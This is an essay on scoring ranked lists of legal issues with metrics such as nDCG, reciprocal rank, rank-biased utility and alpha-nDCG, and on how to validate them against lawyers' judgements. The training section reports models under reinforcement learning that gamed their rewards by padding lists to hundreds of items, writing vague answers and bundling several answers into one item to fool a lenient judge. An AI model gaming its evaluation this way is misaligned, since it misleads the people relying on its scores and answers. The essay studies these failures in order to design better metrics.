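In *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics*, Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz (2018) use a "confidence" constraint from earlier work, which requires a score to fall when a system adds an irrelevant document to the end of its list. Precision at k, reciprocal rank, average precision, nDCG, expected reciprocal rank and rank-biased precision all fail to meet it. Of the 19 existing metrics the paper checked, only expected utility meets it.

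This matters less in web search than in legal memos, where the lawyer always has to decide where to stop. In the web search task that Amigó and colleagues used for their experiments, systems had to return 10,000 documents per query, so the choice of where to stop hardly affected the comparison.

### Cut-offs and length limits

A cut-off stops rewarding guesses beyond position k but doesn't penalize them, so the padded answer still gets 1.00. It doesn't penalize extra guesses within the cut-off either. With three issues per case and a cut-off of 10, a model that has found all three can add seven guesses without lowering its score. A shorter cut-off leaves less room for guessing, but in a case with seven issues, nDCG@4 gives no credit for the last three.

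An evaluator can instead limit the length of the answer. The TREC 2024 evaluation that Pradeep and colleagues describe capped answers at 400 words but did not deduct points for irrelevant text. Longer answers still tended to contain more of the vital nuggets, although answers of the same length varied widely in how many they contained. Pradeep and colleagues suggest finding the best score any system achieves at each length. Similarly, a legal benchmark could plot nDCG against the number of issues listed.

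A word limit restricts analysis as much as it restricts padding. If each issue takes 200 words, a 400-word limit leaves room for only the cap and the breach, so a writer who has spotted all four issues must drop two or treat each more briefly.

### A cost for each irrelevant issue

The evaluator can also give irrelevant issues a negative gain. If that gain is −c, an irrelevant issue at position i subtracts c / log₂(i + 1) from DCG. With c = 0.5, the eight irrelevant issues in the padded answer subtract 1.27 points, and its nDCG falls from 1.00 to 0.76. This is below the focused answer's score and almost level with the buried answer's. At this penalty, the padded answer would need at least six irrelevant issues to score below the focused one.

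Discounting the penalty for an irrelevant issue makes sense if the discount represents the chance that a reader gets that far down the list, since a reader who stops earlier wastes no time on it. Without the discount, the padded answer would lose 4 points and score 0.23.

A cost also determines when a doubtful issue is worth mentioning. Suppose an issue has a gain of g and a probability q of being on the reference list. Adding it to the end of an answer raises the expected score if q × g is greater than (1 − q) × c, which means that

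q > c / (c + g)

| Cost c | nDCG of the padded answer | Lowest q worth listing, minor issue | Lowest q worth listing, decisive issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | above 0 | above 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 33% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 50% | 25% |

With a penalty of 0.5, a model should leave out a minor issue that has a one-in-four chance of being on the list, but a lawyer worried about malpractice would probably mention it. Lowering the penalty to 0.1 would encourage the model to mention it too, but the padded answer would then lose only 0.05. No single penalty can strongly deter padding without also discouraging cautious answers. An evaluator could reduce this conflict by letting the answer put doubtful issues under a separate heading, such as "considered and set aside", and penalizing them less there.

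The penalty can also apply to a good issue that the experts forgot. Suppose the deadline for suing has passed, but nobody put it on the reference list. An answer that adds this point after the four listed issues scores 0.96. An answer that sensibly opens with the deadline scores 0.62, which is worse than the buried answer. Even without the penalty it would score only 0.71, because the unlisted issue pushes the listed ones down.

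For the same reason, matching errors lower the score more. If the judge model misses the cap at the top of an otherwise perfect answer, the penalty lowers nDCG further, from 0.42 to 0.33.

Incomplete answer keys can cause valid answers to be marked wrong. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer is Not Enough*, had a medical model produce ranked lists of answers to 1,149 exam questions. The original key, with one correct answer per question, marked 233 lists as correct. Another 43 lists that it marked wrong contained an answer that medical experts had accepted as valid. Legal issues probably leave at least as much room for disagreement, so an evaluator should have someone read the unmatched issues before deducting points for them.

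### Rank-biased utility

The cost so far applies only to irrelevant items. Rank-biased utility (RBU), which Amigó and colleagues designed to satisfy the confidence constraint along with nine others, charges for every item because reading anything takes effort. If vᵢ is the value that item i adds, e is the effort of reading one item and p is the reader's persistence, then

RBU = p·(v₁ − e) + p²·(v₂ − e) + p³·(v₃ − e) + …

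To find vᵢ, the evaluator multiplies three numbers for each issue the item covers: the issue's weight, how well the item covers it, and the share of the reader's need on that issue that earlier items left unmet. The weights in a case add to 1. In the machine case they are 3/7 for the cap, 2/7 for the breach and 1/7 for each minor issue. If an item covers an issue fully, later items on the same issue add nothing.

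The table gives RBU for p = 0.8 and three levels of effort.

| Answer | e = 0.05 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| All four issues, ideal order | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Buried | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Padded | 0.47 | 0.28 | −0.09 |

With e = 0.1, the complete and well-ordered answer ranks first, the focused answer second and the padded answer last. With e = 0.05, the padded answer still beats the focused one. With e = 0.2, the focused answer beats the complete one, because the penalty for reading about a minor issue now exceeds the 0.14 that the issue adds to the score. A lawyer then loses points for correctly raising late notice. At e = 0.5, one of the values that Amigó and colleagues tried on web search data, even the cap adds less than the penalty for reading about it, so a blank page scores highest in the machine case.

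Here, the effort has to be between about 0.06 and 0.14 to rank the complete answer above the focused one and the focused one above the padded one. The upper limit depends on the case because the weights always add up to 1, so each minor issue gets less weight when there are more of them. If a case has one issue worth 3 points and six worth 1, any effort above 0.11 penalizes the minor ones. A single value for a whole benchmark has to be low enough for the cases with the most issues.

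Amigó and colleagues tested how reliably RBU detects improvements that the other metrics agree on. On real web search results, it scored 0.802, barely above DCG's 0.796. In a simulation with random lists of up to 50 documents, it scored 0.981, while the next best metrics scored 0.771. This suggests that RBU helps when lists differ in length, although the simulation also varied the documents' relevance at random. Agreement among metrics also doesn't show that readers would see an improvement.

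### Length allowances

A penalty per item requires counting the items, which can be hard to do in prose. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, describes a pilot evaluation of eight sets of system answers to 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" Assessors could reliably find the expected nuggets in a response, but listing every piece of information in it to calculate precision proved unworkable.

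Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute for precision. A response had an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contained. Precision P was 1 if the response stayed within the allowance, and otherwise

P = allowance / length

Recall R counted only the vital nuggets. The other nuggets on the list increased the allowance but earned no credit, so including one was meant to be neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. One response to "Who is Christopher Reeve?" contained two of the three vital nuggets and one other, which gave it a recall of 2/3 and an allowance of 300 characters. The final score gave recall five times the importance of precision:

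F = 26 × P × R / (25 × P + R)

The pilot was a trial for TREC 2003, and NIST's *Proceedings* for that year list definition questions as one of three types in the main question-answering task.

A legal version could allow 200 words per matched issue and treat the cap and the breach as vital. If every issue takes 200 words, the focused and buried answers both score 1.00, because order doesn't affect the score. The padded answer has 2,400 words and an allowance of 800, so its precision is 0.33, but it still scores 0.93. With equal weight on recall and precision, it would score 0.50.

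The evaluator can account for order again by replacing recall with nDCG. Under the original weighting, the focused answer then scores 0.83 and the padded answer 0.93. The focused answer scores higher only if nDCG counts no more than about three times as much as precision. Voorhees calls the factor of five arbitrary, and it affected the ranking of systems in the pilot. When precision counted for more, a system with responses averaging 165 characters rose from fourth to first, and the system with the longest responses fell from sixth to last.

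The length allowance penalizes detailed reasoning. A careful 600-word analysis of the cap exceeds its allowance by 400 words, as much as two irrelevant issues would. A valid but unlisted issue also adds words without raising the allowance, although with the original weighting one such issue in a complete answer lowers the score by only 0.01.

Very short items create a different loophole. An answer that states the four issues in 30 words each uses 120 words of its 800-word allowance, so it can add 22 irrelevant issues of the same length before its precision starts to fall. A smaller allowance would close this loophole but penalize reasoning more.

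The pilot also offers a way to avoid penalizing valid issues that the experts didn't think of. Its assessors drew up each list of nuggets after seeing all the systems' responses, so a good point from any system could get onto the list. A legal evaluator could similarly pool the issues from several models' answers and have experts sort them into required, acceptable and irrelevant. Acceptable issues would neither raise nor lower the score. The experts shouldn't know which model raised which issue, and they would have to be strict about what counts as acceptable, because otherwise a model could pad its answers with acceptable trivia.

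Asking graders for a general impression is less reliable. In the pilot's first round, assessors marked each response out of ten for organization, which covered both putting important information first and leaving out irrelevant information. They interpreted this criterion differently, which was the main reason their final scores varied.

### Repeated issues and alpha-nDCG

Padding can also consist of relevant issues in new words. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, designed alpha-nDCG to deal with repetition in search results. Each time a nugget appears again, its gain shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. If an issue is worth g points and earlier items have already raised it n times, the next mention earns

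g × (1 − α)ⁿ

Their example is a search for Norwegian Cruise Lines, with six questions representing what a user might want to know. The top article answers two of them. The second and third each answer one question that earlier articles covered, so with α = 0.5 they earn 1/2 and 1/4. The fifth article earns 2 points because it answers two new questions, and it ranks second in the ideal order.

In their derivation, α is the probability that an item really contains a nugget that the assessor has marked as present. A second mention keeps some value because the first may have been a false match. If a judge model's matches are right 85% of the time, α should be 0.85.

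In the machine case, the earlier answer that splits the cap into three items scores as follows against an ideal list that names each issue once.

| α | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary nDCG, every mention earns full credit) | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 1 (only the first mention earns credit) | 0.89 |

Repeating the cap raises the score unless α is above about 0.74, so a legal benchmark that uses the common value of 0.5 would reward repetition. Merging repeated items before scoring avoids the problem, but alpha-nDCG is still useful when each item is a long passage that covers several issues and overlaps with others.

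Alpha-nDCG can change whether a search technique appears to help. Clarke and colleagues tested pseudo-relevance feedback, in which a system adds words from its top results to the query and searches again. With α = 0, feedback improved the scores, and the improvement was significant at most ranks. At α = 0.5 the improvement disappeared, and at higher values the scores fell below those of the plain search, though not significantly. More recently, Tu and colleagues changed how a search system selected passages so that they covered more of a question. Alpha-nDCG rose from 0.625 to 0.702, while ordinary nDCG rose only from 0.784 to 0.800.

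The metric does not penalize irrelevant issues, so the padded answer, which repeats nothing, still scores 1.00. Some repetition is useful. A lawyer may name the cap in a memo's summary, apply it to the breach and then consider whether it also covers misrepresentation. Clarke and colleagues accept that repetition can make a reader more confident that information is correct, and that a later mention may add details.

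### Reciprocal rank as a training reward

Padding matters more when a developer trains a model on the metric. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model may therefore learn to use any method of raising the score that carries no penalty.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, to answer medical questions with ranked lists. They compared three rewards. The first gave full marks if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the list. The other two gave the reciprocal rank of the correct answer, but one used a program to match its wording and the other used a judge model to identify matches. They then tested each trained model on four sets of medical questions, using a judge model to check the answers.

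| Reward | Average items per list | Correct answer in the list | MRR × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.4 | 40.0% | 33.1 |
| Correct answer anywhere | 5.9 | 56.6% | 40.3 |
| Reciprocal rank, matched by wording | 17.0 | 61.6% | 44.9 |
| Reciprocal rank, matched by judge | 4.5 | 60.9% | 48.7 |

The model produced lists almost four times as long with wording-based matching as with the judge, and found the correct answer about equally often. Matching by wording may have encouraged the longer lists, because including several phrasings raises the chance that one will match. Taveekitworachai and colleagues describe these lists as long but diverse, so the extra length was not simply repetition.

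However, the rise from 2.4 items to 17.0 overstates the effect of the reward. When the researchers asked the starting model to reason before answering, it already produced 186 items on average, many of them repeats. They used a prompt of that kind during training, and the lists were shorter after training than that 186-item average.

The results for other starting models are more striking. The table shows the average number of items per list. The figures before training come from a plain prompt.

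| Starting model | Before training | Reward: correct answer anywhere | Reward: reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1 | 808 | 735 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.0 | 801 | 5.8 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 3.1 | 831 | 814 |
| m1 7B | 13.4 | 773 | 719 |
| AlphaMed 7B | 2.6 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

When Qwen2.5 3B, trained on reciprocal rank, included the correct answer in its list, that answer came fourth on average. The hundreds of items after it had no effect on the score. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that the models began repeating themselves and became less likely to produce the signal that ends an answer. That looks more like a failure to stop than a strategy of guessing, but a reward that doesn't penalize extra items won't correct it. AlphaMed had already undergone reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, which may have made it more stable.

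All these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may stop more sensibly. But the formula creates the same incentive for any model.

### Padding inside an item

A short list can still contain padding. Taveekitworachai and colleagues repeated the judge-based training with a simpler prompt for the judge. The model learned to write vague answers or to group several answers in one item, which the lenient judge scored highly. Under the stricter judge used for testing, MRR fell from 48.7 to 26.2, and the share of lists with the correct answer fell from 60.9% to 31.8%. The lists averaged 3.5 items, so an evaluator who monitored length alone would have seen an improvement.

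Similarly, in training on questions that called for a single answer, the program gave credit whenever the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response, and the model learned to put several answers in the space for one.

The legal equivalent is an item such as "contractual limits and defenses". A lenient judge could match it to the cap or to late notice, although a client would learn about neither from it. A judge prompt should therefore require each item to state one specific question and tie it to the facts, for example by identifying the clause that limits damages. This rule can be unfair to a writer who has good reason to combine two issues, so the evaluator should split such an item in two and reject only items too general to act on.

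### Penalizing length during training

An appendix to the same paper tests a direct remedy. Taveekitworachai and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty based on the number of items L:

penalty factor = max(0, 1 − λ × (L − 1))

With λ = 0.3, a list of one item keeps its full reward, a list of two keeps 70%, a list of four keeps 10%, and a list of five or more keeps nothing. When this penalty was applied to four of the models above, using the reward for a correct answer anywhere in the list, the average list shrank to between 1.2 and 1.4 items, and the share of lists with the correct answer fell by 24 to 33 percentage points.

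They also varied λ for Qwen2.5 7B with the reciprocal rank reward. The run without a penalty produced 4.7 items per list, compared with 17.0 in the main experiment, so list length evidently varies a lot between training runs.

| λ | Average items per list | Correct answer in the list | MRR × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 55.0% | 41.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 36.0% | 33.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 28.6% | 27.7 |
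| 0.5 | 1.0 | 26.0% | 26.0 |

Even the mildest penalty removed most of the list. A short calculation helps explain why. Let q₁ be the probability that the first item is correct and q₂ the probability that the second is. A one-item list has an expected reward of q₁, and a two-item list has (1 − λ) × (q₁ + q₂/2). Adding the second item pays only if

q₂ / q₁ > 2λ / (1 − λ)

A second diagnosis is worth listing only if it is at least 22% as likely as the first when λ = 0.1, or 86% as likely when λ = 0.3. When λ is above one third, adding a second item can never raise the expected score, as long as the model puts its most likely answer first. The lists at λ = 0.5 contained almost exactly one item.

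This penalty would be a poor choice for legal issues because it counts relevant items too. Multiplying nDCG by it with λ = 0.3 gives a perfect four-issue answer 0.10 and the focused answer 0.57. An answer consisting only of the words "liability cap" would score highest, at 0.58. A developer who wants a length penalty could apply it only to items beyond the number on the reference list, so that complete answers are not penalized, or only to items that a judge has found irrelevant.

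### Assigning credit to each position

The training method can also encourage padding, separately from the reward. In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) trained language models to recommend films in conversation, using DCG as the reward. Repeated films and films missing from the catalog scored zero. The standard method compares the total scores of several lists and gives every word in a list the same credit. If the first few recommendations are good, training also reinforces the poor ones at the end.

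In the padded answer, the eight irrelevant issues would share the credit for the cap and the breach. Zhu and colleagues instead compare lists position by position, and credit each item only for its own value and its effect on later items. Their method led to faster learning and better nDCG. It removes undeserved credit from the end of the list, but the lowest credit an irrelevant item there can earn is still zero. If all the lists have irrelevant items in twelfth place, the comparison does not reward stopping at eleven.

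### Rewards for lists of a fixed length

Several papers from 2026 use nDCG as a reward in settings where the model cannot lengthen the list. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) gives a model a fixed set of products or other items and rewards it for the order it puts them in. *SUMMIR* (2026) does the same with sentences about sports, using an order of importance set by human annotators. Its task is close to ranking legal issues by priority, except that the model does not have to find the items it ranks.

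*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) has the model generate the items itself, but scores exactly ten of them. An nDCG reward worked better on every measure than a reward for having the correct item anywhere in the ten. It also worked better than an average of nDCG and recall. With a single correct item, both give 1 for first place, but nDCG gives 0.29 for tenth place and the average gives 0.64, so the model gains less from improving the order under the average. Credit for partly correct items did not help, which is a reason to be careful with half marks for vague legal issues.

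A developer could build a reward for legal answers in the same way. One model would produce a broad pool of possible issues, experts would grade them, and training would reward a second model for how well it ordered them. The second model could not pad the list during training. In use, however, someone would still have to decide how much of the list to show the client, and a model trained only on order would not have been trained to make that decision.

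Mixed rewards can make the score depend on length again. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) tests an equal mixture of nDCG for the retrieved passages and F1 for the answer that a language model writes from them. The equivalent for a list of legal issues would average nDCG with F1 calculated over the issues. This gives 0.74 for the focused answer, 0.88 for the buried one and 0.75 for the padded one. The mixture lowers the padded answer's score by a quarter, but it also puts the buried answer well ahead of the focused one, because F1 ignores order. A penalty for irrelevant issues works better for this purpose, provided that experts have checked the unmatched issues.

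A rising score during training is weak evidence of better answers, whichever reward a developer chooses. Across all the models that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, the final training reward did not reliably predict test performance (the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.27). A developer should therefore test the model with a stricter judge than the one used in training, and have lawyers check a sample of the answers for vague or combined items.

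## Do rank scores agree with professional judgement?

A rank score is useful if professionals who compare two answers usually prefer the one with the higher score. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where a doctor's differential diagnosis is already a list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. Researchers routinely score such lists by rank to compare models and, as in the experiments on padding, to train them.

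### Ranked lists of diagnoses

*MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 625 difficult cases, most of them from medical journals. Each model received the patient's history and images and listed ten diagnoses, from most to least likely. Each case has one primary reference diagnosis and sometimes secondary ones. MRR depends only on the position of the primary diagnosis. For nDCG@10, the primary diagnosis has a gain of 2, each secondary diagnosis 1, and anything else 0.

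Unlike reciprocal rank, nDCG falls when a list omits a secondary diagnosis. In one case, a woman with four years of recurrent pneumonia had a malformed section of lung, the primary diagnosis, and a bacterial infection. The stronger models found the malformation, but every model missed the infection. A list that opens with the malformation and omits the infection has a reciprocal rank of 1 but an nDCG of 2 / 2.63 = 0.76.

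The two metrics mostly put the models in the same order, with a few exceptions.

| Model | Primary diagnosis first | Primary diagnosis in top ten | MRR × 100 | nDCG@10 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.0% | 43.5% | 35.4 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 29.3% | 48.3% | 34.9 | 37.7 |

Qwen puts the primary diagnosis first more often, while LLaMA is more likely to include it somewhere in the list. Qwen has the higher MRR because lower places add little to the score. The gaps are so small that they could easily be due to chance. The gains also affect nDCG less than they appear to, because 334 of the 625 cases have a single diagnosis, and in those cases the gain cancels out.

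The matching rule made more difference than the metric. Wei and colleagues matched diagnoses in two ways, by the World Health Organization's disease codes and by the similarity of their names, as measured by an embedding model. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o both had an MRR of 46.3 when diagnoses were matched by code, but scored 33.6 and 39.8 respectively when they were matched by name.

The paper shows that rank metrics are practical for open-ended diagnosis. Two senior physicians checked the cases and the reference diagnoses, but the paper doesn't report whether doctors preferred the lists that scored higher, so it leaves open whether the metrics agree with doctors' judgement.

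### Credit for near misses

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, object to scores that treat all wrong diagnoses alike. If a patient has influenza, a doctor who suspects another respiratory infection has made a smaller mistake than one who suspects migraine. The paper measures this difference with ICD-10, a disease classification with four levels. A program adds the category, section and chapter above each diagnosis, then calculates F1 on the enlarged sets. A single guess of pneumonia shares its section and chapter with influenza, so it scores 2/4 = 0.50. An upper respiratory infection shares only the chapter and scores 0.25, and migraine scores 0.

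Twenty-two models listed five diagnoses for each of 730 synthetic patients. MediPhi, a small model with medical training, came 20th on the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the five, but second on the new score, which gives credit for near misses. All the models scored between 0.29 and 0.37, however, so a small difference could move a model many places. MediPhi's position changed because the scoring rule changed, and only doctors comparing the lists could confirm that MediPhi's were more useful. The new score also ignores the order of the diagnoses, although an evaluator could use the credit for near misses as the gains in DCG.

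A similar classification of legal issues would need more caution. It would place the time limits for contract and tort claims next to each other, but a client who relies on the wrong one may sue too late and lose the claim.

### Probability and danger

Wei and colleagues told models to sort diagnoses by likelihood. A doctor who sees a patient with a sudden severe headache may think migraine is more likely than bleeding in the brain, but will want to rule out the bleeding first. Ordering by probability and ordering by danger can both be correct, but a metric with one reference order will give one of them a lower score.

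The ophthalmology study by Misaghi and colleagues shows that an answer can give the right diagnosis and still be unsafe. The leading commercial models put the correct diagnosis first in 90.8% of their answers, but a judge model found potential harm in 22.5%. Only about 9% of the answers didn't put it first, so at least 13% must have had both a reciprocal rank of 1 and potential harm. Some of that harm may come from the treatment plans, which the rank doesn't cover. Misaghi and colleagues also cite NOHARM, an evaluation of 31 language models in which omissions caused 76.6% of the potential for severe harm.

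Legal advice has the same conflict. Suppose a dismissed employee has two possible claims, and the deadline for the discrimination claim is Friday.

| Claim | Chance of success | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice pay | 90% | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| Discrimination | 20% | $60,000 | $12,000 |

The notice pay claim ranks first by probability, but the discrimination claim ranks first by what the client stands to lose. If the experts treat the more likely claim as decisive, an answer that sensibly opens with discrimination gets a reciprocal rank of only 0.50. The experts therefore need to know which order the evaluator wants before they grade the issues. For advice to a client, ranking by potential loss is usually better, and the last column could serve as the gains.

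Even then, an average can hide a rare but serious error. Jiang and colleagues propose recording safety-critical errors with a separate flag. A legal benchmark could do the same for urgent deadlines and report how often a model omits one, regardless of its average nDCG. Given NOHARM's figure for omissions, it seems sensible to check whether the deadline appears at all before scoring its position.

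Two other differences make medicine a limited guide to law. Several legal issues usually apply to the same case, while the diagnoses on a list are mostly alternatives to each other. A test can also confirm a diagnosis, but lawyers learn which issue settled a case only after the court has given judgment.

### What legal benchmarks score by rank

No published benchmark seems to score the order of issues in open-ended legal answers. Legal researchers use rank metrics for search results instead. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) reports MRR and nDCG for the Canadian court decisions that a system retrieves. *TUSI* (2026), a benchmark of Persian legal questions, uses both metrics for retrieved statutes because several provisions may bear on one question and their order matters. It scores the written answers on five-point scales for qualities such as legal correctness.

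The benchmarks closest to issue spotting also do not score the order of issues. Xie and colleagues calculate F1, and Piccioli and colleagues had experts rate each extracted issue from 1 to 5 for wording and generality, but not rank the issues. Nagl compares 19 studies of automatic graders for legal answers, and none of them scores issues by rank. So there is no direct evidence on whether nDCG or reciprocal rank agrees with lawyers' opinions of an answer.

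### How far legal graders agree with each other

Any such test would compare the metric with human grades, which are themselves unreliable. In the 1968 study, a single law professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58. Nagl reports 0.63 for BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions in which three reviewers graded the same 45 answers without seeing each other's marks.

Graders can give the same script very different marks. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts on a scale of 0 to 18. They had a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. In another German study, a grading scheme reduced the spread from 5.25 points to 2.94.

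Low reliability limits how well any metric can appear to perform. If single grades have a reliability of r, even a perfect metric can be expected to correlate with them at only about √r. That is 0.76 for the professors and 0.79 for the German reviewers. Averaging the grades of n people raises the reliability to

Rₙ = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58 and n = 17, the formula gives 0.96, the same value the 1968 study found for the average of all its professors. Three graders with r = 0.63 would reach 0.84, and a perfect metric could then have a correlation of about 0.91 with their average. With only one lawyer's grades, the ceiling is less than 0.8, so an evaluator who finds a correlation of 0.7 between nDCG and those grades should judge it against that ceiling.

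Nagl cites a 1972 study by Linn, Klein and Hart for the finding that graders reward major issues more than minor ones. This supports giving major issues larger gains in nDCG, but not discounting issues that appear later. Nagl also notes that longer answers get higher grades, so a metric could correlate with grades simply because the answers it scores highly are longer.

### Comparing answers instead of marking them

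Lawyers may judge more reliably when they compare two answers than when they score answers with a rubric. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practicing lawyers and 30 tasks from commercial legal work, such as drafting a client memo or analyzing a court order. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to each task that were excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. For a given task, each lawyer either scored three answers with an expert's rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs.

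| | Comparing pairs | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap in the first row looks larger than it would for an individual lawyer, because pooling reduces random error. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling doesn't help the rubric in the same way if its criteria miss what separates the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared two answers from different levels on a single criterion, both earned the same points about three quarters of the time.

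Length explains part of the lawyers' success. In 99.3% of the pairs, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 such pairs. The lawyers' rate of choosing the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Under a simple model in which the excellent answers gained as much from being longer as they later lost from being shorter, about two thirds of their original advantage over chance is associated with length. Preferring longer answers need not be bias, because a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis.

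The levels are also artificial, because the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. A real associate may write a thorough memo that is unclear. Different rubrics might have done better, and lawyers who used the existing ones on the same answers agreed only moderately (0.442).

The study didn't deliberately vary the order of issues in the answers, so it doesn't show that lawyers care about order or that a rank metric would beat a rubric. It does give a reason to doubt scores based on a list of expected points. Rank metrics also use such a list, and discounting by position can't make up for a list that omits what lawyers value.

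The results also support asking lawyers for comparisons when testing a metric, and suggest that a judge model should not replace them. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order in 89% of single comparisons, while the lawyers did so in 67%. But a model can be better than lawyers at detecting the level a prompt asked for and still differ from them about which answer is more useful. GPT-5.4's pooled rankings correlated with the lawyers' at only 0.375 when both compared pairs.

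### Evidence from search and debugging

Search researchers have compared metrics with people's preferences for longer. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) found in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* that people preferred the systems that scored higher on a test collection, a fixed set of queries and documents with relevance grades. This held for both ordinary web search and search designed to return varied results.

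People who prefer one list don't necessarily achieve more with it. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues note in *The Good and the Bad System* that early studies did not establish a link between a system's score and its users' success. Scholer (2012) lists studies from 2000 to 2008 in which one system scored significantly better than another but users did no better with it. People can make up for a poor ranking by reading further or searching again. Similarly, a partner can read a badly ordered memo to the end, so its order may affect how long the partner takes but not what the partner advises.

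*Predicting User Preferences* (Sirotkin, 2011) found that counting more results for a query can make a metric worse at predicting which list people prefer. A legal evaluator should therefore test several cut-offs, including very short ones, before assuming that the whole answer should count.

Software debugging is a closer parallel to a busy professional reading a ranked list. A fault-localization tool ranks the lines of a program by how likely each is to contain the bug. Researchers had scored these tools by the percentage of the program a developer would have to inspect before reaching the faulty line. In 2011, Parnin and Orso's *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* tested the assumptions behind such scores by having people use a tool. *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* reports that users lost confidence and gave up after a certain number of lines,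 however large the program was. Even when the tool showed them the right line, they needed some explanation or context to recognize the bug.

The study covered only two bugs, and its participants were students. *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques*, by Ang, Perez and colleagues, lists absolute metrics and further user studies among the study's recommended research directions.

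Both findings matter for legal answers. A liability cap in fourth place is in the top third of a list of twelve issues and at the bottom of a list of four, but the reader reads three other issues first either way. Position should therefore be measured by the number of items or words before the issue, as in DCG and the S-measure, and never as a percentage of the answer. The need for context is harder to build into a formula. An answer that opens with the words "liability cap" gets full credit for its first item, although a client may not see from those two words why the claim could be uneconomic.

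### A validation study for law

The missing experiment would give practitioners the same legal content in different orders. Experts would first grade the issues in each case, using only what an adviser knew at the time. A writer would then draft one paragraph of similar length for each issue, avoiding phrases such as "as noted above" so that the paragraphs make sense in any order. Every version of an answer would then have the same words, and so the same length, which would remove the problem that complicated Yang and colleagues' results.

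The machine case has 24 possible orders, and the most informative ones are those on which the metrics disagree.

| Order of issues | F1 | RR, cap only | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, breach, misrepresentation, late notice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misrepresentation, cap, breach, late notice | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Breach, misrepresentation, cap, late notice | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Misrepresentation, late notice, breach, cap | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

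Almost any rank metric scores the first order above the last, so comparing lawyers' preferences between the second and third is a better test. Reciprocal rank is higher for the order that reaches the cap sooner, while nDCG is higher for the one that opens with a major issue. If lawyers consistently choose one of these two orders, the evaluator learns which metric matches their priorities. If they choose each about equally often, the difference between the two scores has no practical meaning for them.

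The lawyers should judge without knowing the scores, the experts' grades or the purpose of the study. Their instructions should describe a reader and a situation, such as a partner with two minutes before a call. A separate group of lawyers should judge for a reader with an hour. The evaluator should randomize which version appears first, and should report results separately for lawyers from traditions that prescribe an order, such as Germany's, because they may prefer the prescribed order for reasons unrelated to importance.

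Choosing between pairs has a serious weakness here, because a lawyer who has read the first version already knows about the cap when reading the second. A second part of the study should therefore give each lawyer only one version of each case, stop the reading after two minutes and ask what the client should do next. Comparing the share of lawyers who mention the cap in each version would show whether order changes the advice. Given the mixed record of search metrics, the two parts could well give different results.

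The study need not be very large. If lawyers truly prefer one order 60% of the time, about 200 independent judgments give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. At Yang and colleagues' median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, these would take between six and seven hours of lawyers' time for each pair of orders. Judgments from the same lawyer or about the same case tend to be similar, so the study should collect more than 200 and cover many cases.

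Metrics should be judged against how often lawyers agree with each other. In Yang and colleagues' data, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2% of the time. If lawyers agree about order at a similar rate, a metric that predicts two thirds of individual choices does about as well as the majority of other lawyers. An evaluator who fits gains or discounts to the lawyers' choices should test them on different cases, as Nagl advises for calibrating judge models, or the metric will look better than it is.

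Reordering the issues alone can't show how lawyers weigh order against omissions. A further comparison could test this by pairing the buried answer, which covers every issue but puts the cap last, with a focused answer of the same length that omits the two minor issues and analyses the cap and the breach in more depth. If lawyers prefer the focused answer, they agree with nDCG's ranking. If they prefer the complete one, the evaluator should reduce the discount or the difference between the gains. If the order of the issues affects neither their choices nor their advice, a weighted coverage rubric is enough.
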